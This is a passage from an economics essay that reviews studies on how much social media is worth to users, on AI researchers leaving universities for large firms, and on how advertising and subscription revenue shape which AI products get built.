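An ordinary valuation study would have stopped at $55 and recorded it as the benefit of TikTok. But that figure has two parts:

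payment to quit alone = value of the platform's existence + harm of being left out

For TikTok, the ordinary estimate is 55 = −24 + 79, where 79 is the harm of being left out. The estimate includes this harm as a benefit, so a platform appears more valuable the more it hurts people who don't use it.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a platform can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use it. Their examples are TikTok, which hides comments from people without accounts, and X, which hides full threads from them. An engineer who builds such a feature may raise both the company's revenue and the usual estimate of consumer surplus while leaving people worse off.

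Students' own explanations fit this account. Among users who would rather the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid an average of $65 for the others to quit.

Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the exercise with 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, to check whether the students' answers simply reflected a dislike of technology companies or of seeing their friends stare at phones. Respondents valued the apps less when the question was about everyone quitting, but the value remained large and positive, and only 5% wanted to live in a world without them. Google Maps is also a free product from an advertising company, so the trap seems to come from the social part of social media rather than from how a service earns its money.

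The negative numbers may not be reliable. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the apps more. The mass deactivation also never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up and no university reached that number. The researchers admit that their instructions came close to deception. But students in the Instagram study put the chance of a mass deactivation at 45% on average, so most do not seem to have dismissed it as unrealistic.

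The result for TikTok is much stronger than the one for Instagram. The median TikTok user would have given up $10 for everyone to quit, while the median Instagram user would have wanted $10 in compensation. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a campus-wide break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. Some users may want a month off with all their friends without wanting to lose TikTok permanently.

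Bursztyn and colleagues favour changing the features that make people feel left out, such as default notification settings, and helping groups take breaks together. (Some of them have founded a company, Nomo, that organises such breaks.) They also consider taxing social media use, whereas Romer proposes taxing advertising revenue. A tax high enough to drive every student in the experiment off the platforms would leave them better off on average. A low tax would help non-users but hurt those who stayed, because their network would shrink. Bursztyn and colleagues are not convinced that having more platforms would help, which is a reason to doubt that competition policy would solve the problem.

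### What happens to people who quit alone

If the students are right about being left out, people who quit alone should feel worse. In experiments they usually feel slightly better.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on leaving social media in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. In a smaller experiment, published in 2020, two of them recruited 2,897 people through Facebook advertisements and paid some of them to leave Facebook for four weeks. The median participant wanted about $100 to do this. Yet leaving improved subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

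The later experiment covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week, so that both groups deactivated their accounts. At the end, they asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

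Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is no longer statistically significant by the study's own test after correcting for the many outcomes examined. The average effect is equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The improvement from leaving Facebook is about 22% of the effect of a typical psychological treatment, and the improvement from leaving Instagram is about 15%.

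Some groups may gain more from leaving than others. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, which fits the common worry about the app's effect on young women. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

The results depend just as much on what people did with the time they saved. Software on some participants' phones showed that those who left Facebook freed 37 minutes a day and spent about three-quarters of it on other apps. Those who left Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. So the experiment mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with YouTube, TikTok and the web. If all of these were equally bad for people, it would find almost no effect.

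Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. Some authors worked for Meta, though the academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. The two groups also differed in how much they could earn.

People may demand $100 to leave Facebook, even though leaving makes them feel a little better, because they are wrong about what it will be like. Bursztyn and colleagues allow that the fear of exclusion may be partly a misperception. If so, the trap is weaker than it looks, because anyone who tries quitting will find it bearable. Another possibility is that questions about mood miss much of what people value. A user who leaves may feel calmer and still regret missing a cousin's wedding photographs. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and there is no agreed way to convert 0.06 standard deviations into dollars.

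### Using it more than one intends

People may also use social media for longer than they want to, the problem Hobart conceded in his defence of advertising. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, which they describe in *Digital addiction* (2026). An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

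The researchers paid one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group, which suggests that social media use is a habit that weakens when people cut back for a while.

Another group received a tool for setting daily limits on each app. 89% used it without being paid to, and it cut their use by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

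Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. They put the loss from this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for the 254 million American users. They compare this loss with estimates that a single platform gives Americans a consumer surplus of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, and conclude that overuse does not make social media harmful overall.

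The loss may seem too small when nearly a third of all use is unwanted. At 48 minutes a day, unwanted use adds up to 16.8 hours over three weeks, so each hour costs the user only about 27 cents. The figure is low because it measures only how much worse off the user is than if they had spent the hour on something else. The last ten minutes of an evening on Instagram may be only slightly worse than going to bed, though the first ten, when people reply to their friends, may be worth a lot.

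However, the estimates of surplus come from studies in which people quit alone, so they may include the harm of being left out. Subtracting $20 billion from them would correct for poor self-control but not for this larger problem. The effect of self-control problems also varies widely around the average, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

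The experiment is also dated, since it took place during the pandemic and before short videos spread to most platforms. Its participants were adults with an average age of 34, whereas most public concern is about teenagers. In March 2026 Meta and Google were found liable in an American court for deliberately designing addictive platforms. That decision concerned the companies' conduct and does not show how common the harm is.

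Still, the 31% matters for the argument about talent. If advertisers pay as much for an unwanted minute as for a wanted one, nearly a third of a platform's advertising revenue may depend on use that people would have preferred to avoid. An engineer who eliminated that use would help users but lose the company a great deal of money.

### Facebook without advertisements

So far the experiments have tested the service rather than the advertisements, which might do harm of their own or might help people find things they want to buy.

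Since 2013 Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users on a version with no advertisements in the main feed. Users stay in this group for as long as they have the account, so they have never seen an advertisement in that feed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed people in this group and users who do see advertisements. The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, compared with $31.04 for the median user with them. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be chance. Plausible effects of advertisements range from lowering Facebook's value by $3.06 a month to raising it by $1.25.

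This finding makes it less surprising that so few Europeans paid Meta €10 or more a month to remove ads. It is also more reliable than the valuations themselves, because fear of missing out may inflate everyone's answers but should do so about equally in both groups. Comparing the groups therefore removes most of the distortion.

The estimate is less precise than it sounds. Even with 53,000 people, the experiment cannot rule out a nuisance worth $3.06 per user per month, which would cancel almost all of Facebook's average worldwide revenue of $3.18. Most of the surveyed countries are richer than the world average, and Facebook earned more there ($5.12 a month per user in Europe). The revenue from advertisements therefore probably outweighs users' annoyance, although the experiment does not quite settle this.

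Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, perhaps because the advertisements sent them to shops or replaced posts that would have held their attention. The value people placed on the service did not clearly differ between the groups, so time spent may be a poor measure of how good a service is. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that Facebook and Instagram users respond only weakly to the amount of advertising.

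The experiment has two larger gaps. First, it removes advertisements for only one person in two hundred, while advertising to everyone else continues to fund the service. If Facebook removed advertisements for everyone, it would need another source of revenue, and prices in the shops might change too. Second, the experiment measures only what people think of Facebook, so it may miss the harm to someone who buys a bad pair of shoes because of an advertisement but blames the shoes rather than Facebook.

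Four of the seven authors work for Meta, and a fifth did during the research. Such ties are hard to avoid, since no outsider could have run the experiment, but they are a reason to want a similar experiment from another platform.

### Shoppers, small firms and stolen sales

In slides on the Facebook experiment, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that advertisements can save shoppers the trouble of searching, but that poorly targeted ones can steer them towards irrelevant or more expensive products.

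Some evidence suggests that less effective advertising hurts shoppers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deisenroth and others, which found that when digital advertising in the United States suddenly became less effective, product prices rose and large firms gained market share. They also cite research suggesting that digital advertising helped small craft brewers expand. Both findings are consistent with the idea that advertising helps new firms challenge established ones. Deisenroth works for Meta and also co-authored the Facebook experiment.

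If this is right, it would count against Rachel's assumption that firms' advertisements simply cancel out, but it wouldn't show that advertising creates as much value as it earns. For example, an established firm might sell 10,000 pairs of shoes at $100 a pair, with each pair costing $60 to make. A newcomer with the same costs advertises and takes 1,000 of those sales. The competition lowers the price to $95, and 500 people who had found $100 slightly too much now buy a pair from the established firm.

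The newcomer earns $35 on each of its 1,000 pairs, or $35,000, all of it on sales that its rival would otherwise have made. The original 10,000 buyers save $5 each, or $50,000 in total, but the sellers lose the same amount. Society gains from the 500 extra pairs. If their buyers value them at $97.50 on average, each pair is worth $37.50 more than it cost to make, or $18,750 in total. The advertising is worthwhile for society if it cost less than that to produce and deliver. If it cost $25,000, it would still have been profitable for the newcomer but wasteful for society.

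So even a campaign that only takes customers from a rival can do some good by lowering prices, though that good can be much smaller than the advertiser's profit. To know which case is typical, we would need to know how many of the sales from advertisements are new and how much the advertisements lower prices, neither of which the Facebook experiment measures.

### One more engineer

These studies provide evidence on whether a service helps its users and whether the advertisements harm them. Whether talent is misallocated depends instead on how much one more engineer improves the service or the advertisements, and almost no research measures this.

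The total value of a platform is a poor guide to the value of recent work on it. Facebook could be worth $49 a month to an American user because of what its engineers built fifteen years ago, or because her relatives are there. The valuations are even weak evidence that recent work has added little. The median was $48 a month in an American study published in 2019 and $49 in the 2022 survey, though thousands of engineers worked on Facebook in between. However, the two studies recruited people differently, and rivals such as TikTok grew in the meantime, which would have made Facebook easier to give up even if it had improved.

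Even if a social media platform harms its users overall, some of the work on it can do good. If TikTok makes the average student worse off, an engineer who makes it more compelling probably does harm, but one who makes it less intrusive or removes fraudulent advertisements does good, and the two might work on the same team.

Measuring the effect of a single engineer directly is close to impossible. The hypothetical engineer's move from a university to a platform benefited society overall if users gained more than $0.3 million a year from it. If the platform has 3 billion users and hires 1,000 such engineers, together they need to create $300 million a year in benefits for users, which is 10 cents per user per year, or less than a cent a month. The smallest difference the Facebook experiment could reliably detect was $3.18 a month, about 380 times as much. Precision grows only with the square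 root of the number of people surveyed, so detecting the engineers' contribution the same way would take more than 7 billion respondents.

A platform could better estimate its engineers' value to users by testing many engineers' work at once. Facebook's experiment shows that a company can keep a random group of users on a different version for years. It could keep a random group on an old version of the system that ranks posts, then ask those users and users of the current version how much money they would need to give up the service. If users of the current version asked for much more, that would suggest that the engineers who improved the system had created real value for them. But this test would share the weakness of the first valuation studies. Users would also ask for more if the current version made them more afraid to leave while their friends stayed.

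## What is lost and gained when AI researchers join large firms

Researchers, unlike a platform's engineers, leave a public record of their work in papers, patents and citations, so economists can compare a person's output before and after a change of employer. Two large studies from 2026 both find that people who leave universities for companies publish much less. It is harder to say how much that matters or what society gets in return.

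### Finding 42,000 researchers in payroll records

Researchers who join companies often stop publishing, so they can't be tracked through papers alone. To follow them, Ufuk Akcigit, Craig Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Nathan Goldschlag linked papers to US Census employment records in *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. These records come from state unemployment insurance and show researchers' employers and pay whether or not they keep publishing.

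The linking is difficult because a paper gives an author's name and institution but no date of birth or home address. The economists searched Census records for people with the right name who lived within 50 miles of the institution, which often produced several candidates. They then found the institution in the government's register of employers and kept the candidate who, according to job records, had worked there within two years of the paper. If two people called Wei Chen live near Pittsburgh and only one has worked for Carnegie Mellon University, she is probably the author. This method worked for 63% of paper-author pairs.

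Two definitions affect the results. An AI researcher is anyone who has published more papers in AI, or a neighbouring field such as computer vision, than in any other field, even if they have since stopped publishing. "Industry" means every employer except universities and similar schools, so it includes hospitals and banks as well as Google.

By these definitions, 48% of American AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Industry's share of AI papers grew much less, from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. Because industry's share of papers is so much smaller than its share of researchers, many industry researchers probably do work that few academics would call research.

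Universities gained AI researchers even as industry's share rose. The number the study found in universities roughly tripled over the two decades, from 3,800 to 12,000, while the number in industry rose from 3,500 to 22,500. But Akcigit and colleagues think that a growing proportion of the academics are doctoral students and part-time teachers.

### The gap in pay

The table shows what a researcher had to earn to be among the best paid in each sector, in 2015 dollars.

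| Threshold | 2001 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1% in academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10% in industry | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Top 10% in academia | $183,500 | $185,700 |

At the top 1%, the pay gap between the sectors grew roughly fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by only 75%. The industry figures include vested shares and exercised options, but not unexercised options or any later rise in share value, so the true gap is probably wider.

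The table compares the best-paid people in industry with a different group, the best-paid people in academia, so it doesn't show what any of them would gain by moving. To estimate that gain, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years later, those who went to industry earned 63% more than they would have if their pay had followed the same path as the other group's.

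Many of the researchers who left academia were presumably postdocs or others early in their careers, and most were not star professors. The study's averages imply that they earned about $57,000 a year before they left, compared with about $90,000 for those who moved between universities. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1% of older researchers. The rate for those under 40 had been 4.4% in 2010.

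More of the young academics who leave academia now join incumbent firms, which the study defines as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. After 2017, the share of young academics moving to an incumbent each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other employers stayed at 2.6%. Incumbents' share of those leaving therefore rose from half to about 60%. Akcigit and colleagues connect this shift to the transformer, published in 2017, which works best with the huge amounts of data and computing power that large firms have.

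But some of the increase may come from defining incumbents as firms at least 20 years old. Facebook, founded in 2004, was still too young to count when the data ended in 2021, but Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018. If the Census data date Google from its founding, a researcher who joined it in 2019 counts as moving to an incumbent, while one who joined in 2016 does not. Such a reclassification can't easily explain the whole increase, since moves to non-incumbents would then have fallen, but it makes the timing less informative.

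### 65% fewer papers, 530% more patents

Akcigit and colleagues used the same comparison to study research output, following people who changed jobs between 2004 and 2018 for three years before and after the move. Comparing two kinds of movers is better than comparing movers with people who stayed, because people who change jobs may be unusually ambitious or unhappy. Before the move, the two groups' output had followed similar trends.

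Three years after the move, researchers who had gone to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison implies they otherwise would have, and obtained 530% more patents. The two percentages suggest that society swaps a moderate number of papers for a flood of patents, but they start from very different numbers. Before moving, these researchers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. So for each researcher,

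papers: 2.09 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.73 a year, a loss of about 1.4

patents: 0.06 × (1 + 5.30) = 0.38 a year, a gain of about 0.3

Over three years, a researcher who joins a large firm publishes about four fewer papers and obtains one extra patent. The patent figure is very imprecise because few academics have any patents. The study's margin of error runs from an increase of about 120% to one of about 1,700%, or from roughly one extra patent every fourteen years to one every year.

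The estimate for papers is much more certain, but it doesn't prove that the company caused the whole decline. A researcher who has tired of writing papers is more likely to accept a job where papers aren't expected, and might have written fewer anyway. The similar trends before the move make a gradual loss of interest unlikely, but they don't rule out a sudden one.

Researchers who left for industry had been less prolific than those who moved between universities, writing 2.09 papers a year compared with 3.39. The 2.09 average covers every kind of non-academic employer, and the pattern is different for the largest technology firms.

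### What one accepted paper does to a career

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses online professional profiles to follow the careers of about 150,000 people who published at computer science conferences, which are often more prestigious in this field than journals. Its "top firms" are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM.

Three years after finishing a doctorate, 26% of 2005 graduates had a tenure-track job (one that can lead to a permanent professorship) and 5% worked for a top firm. Among 2020 graduates, 15% had a tenure-track job and 11% worked for a top firm. The shift was slightly stronger among graduates of the 50 leading departments.

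People with AI papers were especially likely to join a top firm. This could mean that the firms look for good researchers, or only that people who already want to work at Google choose to write about AI. The ideal experiment would accept papers at random and then track their authors' careers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, unintentionally comes fairly close to this.

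Three or four referees rate each paper submitted to ICLR, usually on a scale from 1 to 10, where 6 means "marginally accept", and an editor then decides whether to accept it. Papers with an average below 5 nearly always fail and more than 80% of those above 6.5 succeed, but the outcome for those in between depends a lot on the editor. Miserocchi and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which a second editor rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. ICLR publishes the rejected papers and their ratings, so outsiders can see whose papers narrowly missed acceptance.

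The study compares 5,826 authors whose first submission succeeded with 11,963 whose first submission failed. None of them worked for a top firm in the year before the conference. A simple comparison would be unfair, because the accepted papers typically had ratings of about 6.3 and the rejected ones about 4.0. The economists therefore estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the ratings and from the author's age, education, earlier jobs and publications. Each accepted author counts once, and each rejected author counts with a weight of

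weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A rejected author who had a 75% chance of acceptance gets a weight of 3, and one who had a 10% chance gets a weight of 1/9. With these weights, the rejected group has the same typical rating, average age and job history as the accepted group.

Acceptance made an author about 3 percentage points more likely to work for a top firm a year after the conference, and between 4.5 and 6.7 points more likely in the second and third years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points by the third year, and only about 2 points for people with established academic jobs. Among the students and postdocs, a lasting effect on jobs at top firms appeared only for men. Acceptance made women about 7 points more likely to have a tenure-track job a year or two later, though this result is based on just 728 women.

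Even after weighting, the rejected papers had a slightly lower average rating (6.16 compared with 6.54), so a little of the effect may come from better work rather than acceptance itself. Still, the result shows fairly convincingly that the largest firms respond to the same evidence of ability as university hiring committees. They compete for people whom universities also want, and they find them by reading openly published research.

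### About 3,000 missing papers a year

ICLR's decisions show whom the firms hire, but not what those people do afterwards. To study that, Miserocchi and colleagues use a second comparison, which has no random element. They follow about 30,000 researchers for five years before and after their first career move, which was either to a top firm or to a tenure-track job. The table shows how those who joined a top firm had changed by the fifth year after the move, relative to those who took a tenure-track job. "Highly cited" means in the top tenth of cited work by citations over three years.

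| | Year before the move | Change by the fifth year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI papers a year | 0.21 | −0.10 (−46%) |
| Other computer science papers a year | 0.28 | −0.18 (−65%) |
| Chance of publishing anything that others cite | 25.7% | −10.9 points |
| Chance of highly cited AI work | 0.8% | +0.4 points |
| Chance of highly cited work in other areas | 1.5% | −0.4 points |

Paper counts are lower than in the Census study because they include only papers at 89 leading conferences. Before they moved, people who joined top firms published more than those who took tenure-track jobs, particularly in AI.

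From these results, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science are missing each year because researchers chose top firms over universities. Both totals would result if about 10,700 researchers each published less by the amounts in the table. The economists call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and give two reasons to treat it with caution.

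The estimate of how much output is lost when researchers join top firms could be too high or too low. Researchers who hope to be hired by these firms may work unusually hard beforehand. Someone who normally publishes one paper every two years might publish two in the year before she applies to Google. The calculation would then count her return to her normal rate as a loss, making the estimate too high. However, future employees of the top firms were also increasing their output faster than their academic counterparts. If they would have kept this up at a university, the estimate is too low.

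Co-authorship is another reason to think the estimate of lost papers is too high. Computer scientists rarely write alone, and the accepted ICLR papers had about five authors on average. If three people who left for Google would have written a paper together, adding up their individual losses counts that paper three times. If only one of them had left, the other two may well have written it without her.

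The calculation also assumes that everyone who joined a top firm could have had a tenure-track job. Universities would have needed thousands more of these jobs, at a time when the share of new graduates who got them was falling. Many of these researchers would probably have gone to smaller companies, where they might have published just as little.

### Citations and novelty

The last two rows of the table show a gain as well as a loss. People who join top firms write fewer papers, but they become one and a half times as likely to produce highly cited AI work. The chance is small to begin with, so this amounts to about one extra success for every 250 researchers each year. They also become less likely to produce highly cited work in the rest of computer science, including security and robotics, which is part of a wider worry that research topics are narrowing.

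Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, they find that researchers' work tends to be less novel and have less impact after a move to industry. Novelty is usually measured by whether a paper combines ideas or sources that earlier papers did not. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), some of the same team found that citations rose after a move to industry and only later declined.

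These results need not conflict with the rise in highly cited AI papers. If a company put most of its researchers on routine problems and a few on very influential ones, average impact would fall while the number of highly influential papers rose. The studies also cover different employers, since six technology firms are only part of industry.

Liang and colleagues, whom Miserocchi and colleagues cite, find that academic teams in AI are more likely to produce novel work, while industry teams produce work with more citations. A new idea is often worth little until someone develops it, but a field where everyone develops existing ideas will eventually run short of them. Both kinds of team may therefore be doing what they do best. We can't tell from the evidence whether too few researchers now remain to produce the new ideas.

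### Students who arrive after the professor has left

A professor who leaves for a firm also stops teaching. The students she would have taught learn less, and her new employer doesn't compensate them, so their loss is an externality of the move. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) try to measure this loss by looking at whether those students start AI companies.

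One study found 211 AI professors in North America who left their universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. Google and DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Only one professor left in 2004, but 40 left in each of 2017 and 2018. The professors who left were also increasingly prominent. At the universities that lost someone, they accounted for about 5% of citations to AI faculty in the earlier years and almost 19% in 2018.

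Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 graduates of 84 universities who founded AI start-ups. When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), nearly 5% fewer graduates became AI founders. Their companies also raised about 20%, or $1.66 million, less in early funding. Departures in the three years before graduation had no clear effect.

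This timing is the best clue to the cause. A student who graduates five years after a professor leaves has probably never taken her course, while one who graduates a year after has already learned something from her. The effect was also stronger for postgraduates and when the departing professor specialized in deep learning, which fits the idea that students missed out on advanced knowledge.

Gofman and Jin check several other explanations. A local downturn is unlikely, since 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. Trouble at the university is also unlikely, because its graduates founded as many other information technology companies as before. The departures also don't seem to have driven away the best doctoral applicants. Companies may have hired more of these students years later, though the pattern of departures makes that less plausible.

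The effect is small in absolute terms. A 5% reduction across all 84 universities would mean about 25 fewer founders over nine years. During a somewhat longer period, 62 of the departing professors founded companies, which raised an average of $23 million in less than two years. If start-ups were all that mattered, the departures might have done more good than harm. But few professors start companies, and the departures probably also hurt students who would have become researchers, teachers or civil servants, whom the study doesn't count.

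### Why an incumbent might pay for an idea and shelve it

A dominant firm may hire a researcher mainly to keep her away from rivals, and it might also leave her ideas unused. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) shows why, using a model in which an inventor has an idea for a product that would replace an incumbent's. She can take the idea to a new firm, which will use it, or to the incumbent, which might shelve it to protect its existing product.

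Suppose the incumbent earns $10 million from its existing product. The new product would earn $12 million and cost $3 million to develop, so a new firm would make $9 million from it. The incumbent would gain only $2 million in revenue, because it would lose the income from the old product, so developing the new one isn't worth the cost. But if the new firm gets the idea, the incumbent loses its $10 million. It will therefore pay up to $10 million for the inventor, outbid the new firm and leave the idea unused. Economists call an incumbent's weaker incentive to replace its own product the Arrow replacement effect.

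Marginal Revolution's *The Arrow Replacement Effect and the Dynamics of US Inventors* (2023) describes a study by two economists of about 760,000 American inventors with 3.6 million patents granted between 2000 and 2016. The study compared inventors hired by incumbents with inventors hired by firms no more than five years old. Those who joined incumbents earned 12.6% more, and their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%.

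The model predicts higher pay for lower output, but other causes would produce the same result. Large firms may be slower, or they may ask inventors to protect existing products. NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* describes the second, a shift from looking for breakthroughs to making discoveries that defend the firm's position. Some of that work is useful to customers, unlike shelving an idea, which benefits only the incumbent.

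Inventors become less productive at incumbents, while AI researchers obtain many more patents after joining industry. Both can be true because almost any company will produce more patents per researcher than a university does, and a young company may still produce more than an old one. The inventor study covers all industries and ends before the transformer was introduced, so it gives a reason to suspect that large AI firms waste talent but little evidence that they do.

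### What the firms add

The strongest argument for these moves is that the purpose of research is to benefit people, not to produce papers. A better translation system or medical tool may reach millions of people without resulting in a publication, and a researcher at a large firm can put an idea into such a product within months. Gofman and Jin list the chance to do this at scale as part of what attracts professors to industry, along with data, computing power and pay.

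Researchers who join large firms also gain better equipment. In 2011 Google Brain was training neural networks on clusters of about 16,000 processors, and few universities could have offered anything similar. If a researcher's best idea needs a machine that her department can't buy, keeping her at the university preserves her output of papers but may prevent her from pursuing the idea. The publication data offer some support for this. Among the areas of AI that Miserocchi and colleagues examine, output fell least in language processing, where large computers and private data are most valuable. Firms also openly published some of the most important advances in that area, including the transformer.

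The Census figures give a rough estimate of how much the lost papers must be worth for a move to do harm. A 63% rise on $57,000 is about $36,000 a year. Suppose this equals the extra value the researcher creates for her employer, and that none of it is business stealing. Each year, society then gains $36,000 from the move and loses about 1.4 papers. It is worse off only if the average lost paper is worth more than about $26,000 to people who never pay for it.

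For someone whose pay rises by $1.5 million, the same calculation gives a threshold of more than $1 million a paper. The transformer paper was worth more than that and a paper nobody reads is worth less than $26,000, but nobody has a good estimate for the average paper. The threshold is higher if the company earns much more from the researcher than it pays her, and lower if her work mainly takes customers from a rival or if her students lose a good teacher.

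Someone can accept the evidence on lost papers and still think that most of the moves are good for society. Akcigit and colleagues say they don't try to work out the best division of researchers between universities and companies. That would require a model of how knowledge is produced and sold, and of how much the firms compete.

### Work that leaves no public record

A fall in publications after researchers join a large firm doesn't show whether their talent is being used very well or completely wasted. One researcher might spend five years improving a model that millions of people use, another might work on a product that her employer shelves, and a third might sit at home on garden leave. If none of them publishes again, all three look the same in databases of papers and patents.

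Patents capture some of the work that papers miss, but a patent has to describe the invention, so a firm may prefer to keep a better training method secret. Patents are also a poor measure of social value, since some exist mainly to obstruct competitors. Citations show only which work other researchers found useful. A method for ranking advertisements may receive thousands, while a careful safety test that leads a regulator to act may receive a dozen.

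All the evidence is also old for this field. The Census data end in 2021, and the job changes used to measure output end in 2018. The data on computer scientists run to 2023, but the ICLR authors had all made their first submission by 2020, and the six top firms include neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the leading labs have become more secretive, which would make the fall in publications larger, and competition for staff has become much fiercer. The reported Meta offer that Sanders and Schneier mention, worth $62.5 million a year, is more than twenty times the 2021 threshold for the top 1%, even after adjusting for inflation. However, one reported offer is weak evidence of what other researchers earn, and nobody has yet extended the Census figures beyond 2021.

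Counting papers may soon become a pointless way to measure researchers' work. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in one day, more than two-thirds of the number of AI papers that Miserocchi and colleagues count as missing in a whole year. Because AI did most of the mathematics, the total is a very poor measure of how OpenAI's researchers spent their time, even though it would make them look like extraordinarily productive academics.

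## How owners and revenue shape which AI applications get built

A firm's products are better evidence than its papers of what its researchers work on. A lab mostly builds what its owner can earn money from. Owners that sell advertising earn more from products that keep people on a service or get them to buy something. Those that sell subscriptions earn from whatever users will pay for, and business customers pay for tools that save labour.

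### One tool, three sources of revenue

Suppose a family needs 20 minutes to work out which state benefits it can claim, and a lab could build an assistant that does it in 5. Ten million people would use it once a month, saving 30 million hours a year in total. If they value their time at $10 an hour, the time saved is worth $300 million a year.

The gain to the lab's owner is a separate question. Facebook made about $16 a month from a typical user in the United States and Canada in 2022, and Americans who left it for an experiment freed up 37 minutes a day. Facebook therefore earns very roughly 90 cents per hour of a user's attention. If people had been spending those 30 million hours on an advertising-funded platform, the assistant would reduce the platform's revenue by about $26 million a year.

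A lab that sells subscriptions might instead sign up 500,000 of the users at $8 a month, for $48 million a year. For a lab that sells to employers, a tenth of the saved hours might be working time worth $40 an hour. If it charged employers a quarter of that saving, it would earn $30 million.

The loss to an advertising firm is often smaller in practice, because people leave a slow service for a faster one. Google, for example, became rich by making search quick. Many advertisers also pay for clicks or purchases rather than for minutes, so an assistant that leads someone quickly to a shop can earn more than one that keeps them talking. But this rewards firms only for answering questions that can lead to a sale. "Which mattress should I buy?" is worth much more to an advertiser than "Why can't I sleep?", unless the answer to the second question is also a product.

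Some useful applications earn little from any of these sources. *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Dubach's essay on AI and science, mentions researchers who use AlphaFold's free protein structures to study malaria, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. Most patients with these diseases have little money, so neither they nor advertisers would pay for the research. A safety test that protects everyone is also hard to sell, because people benefit whether or not they pay for it. Money for such work has to come from profits made elsewhere, taxes or donations.

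### What five firms have released

The table gives examples of what the firms have released or announced since the start of 2025. Only GitHub Copilot, the advertisements in Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's characters are older. The table does not show how many people work on each product.

| Firm | Advertising | Generated video and characters | Coding | Science and medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
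| Alphabet | AI Max, which matches search ads to queries and rewrites them | Video generation in YouTube Shorts | Jules, Antigravity | AlphaGenome, AlphaEvolve |
| Meta | GEM, a model for choosing ads | Vibes, a feed of generated videos; AI characters | Bought Conductor | OMol25, a set of molecular simulations |
| OpenAI | Ads in ChatGPT | Sora, an app for generated videos | Codex | Proofs of open problems |
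| Anthropic | None | None | Claude Code | Claude for Life Sciences |
| Microsoft | Ads in Copilot | Mico, an animated character for Copilot | GitHub Copilot | MAI-DxO, Microsoft Discovery |

Meta fits the theory best. In November 2025 it said that GEM had raised ad conversions, the purchases and other actions that follow an ad, by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed. If a 3% rise in conversions brought in 3% more revenue, Meta would now gain about $1.9 billion a quarter, twice what DeepMind cost to run in all of 2019. Society would gain less than Meta if many of the purchases came at a rival's expense.

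Alphabet has a similar reason to put AI into advertising, but its cloud customers also give it reasons to build AI for other uses. In the second quarter of 2026, its search revenue grew by 17%, its YouTube advertising revenue by 13% and its cloud revenue by 82% (Whiting, 2026, *Alphabet Reports Strong Q2 With AI Momentum Driving Growth*).

Advertising explains generated video less well. Meta launched Vibes in September 2025, and OpenAI, which had no advertising at the time, launched Sora within a week. A company also wants a large audience if it hopes to sell subscriptions later.

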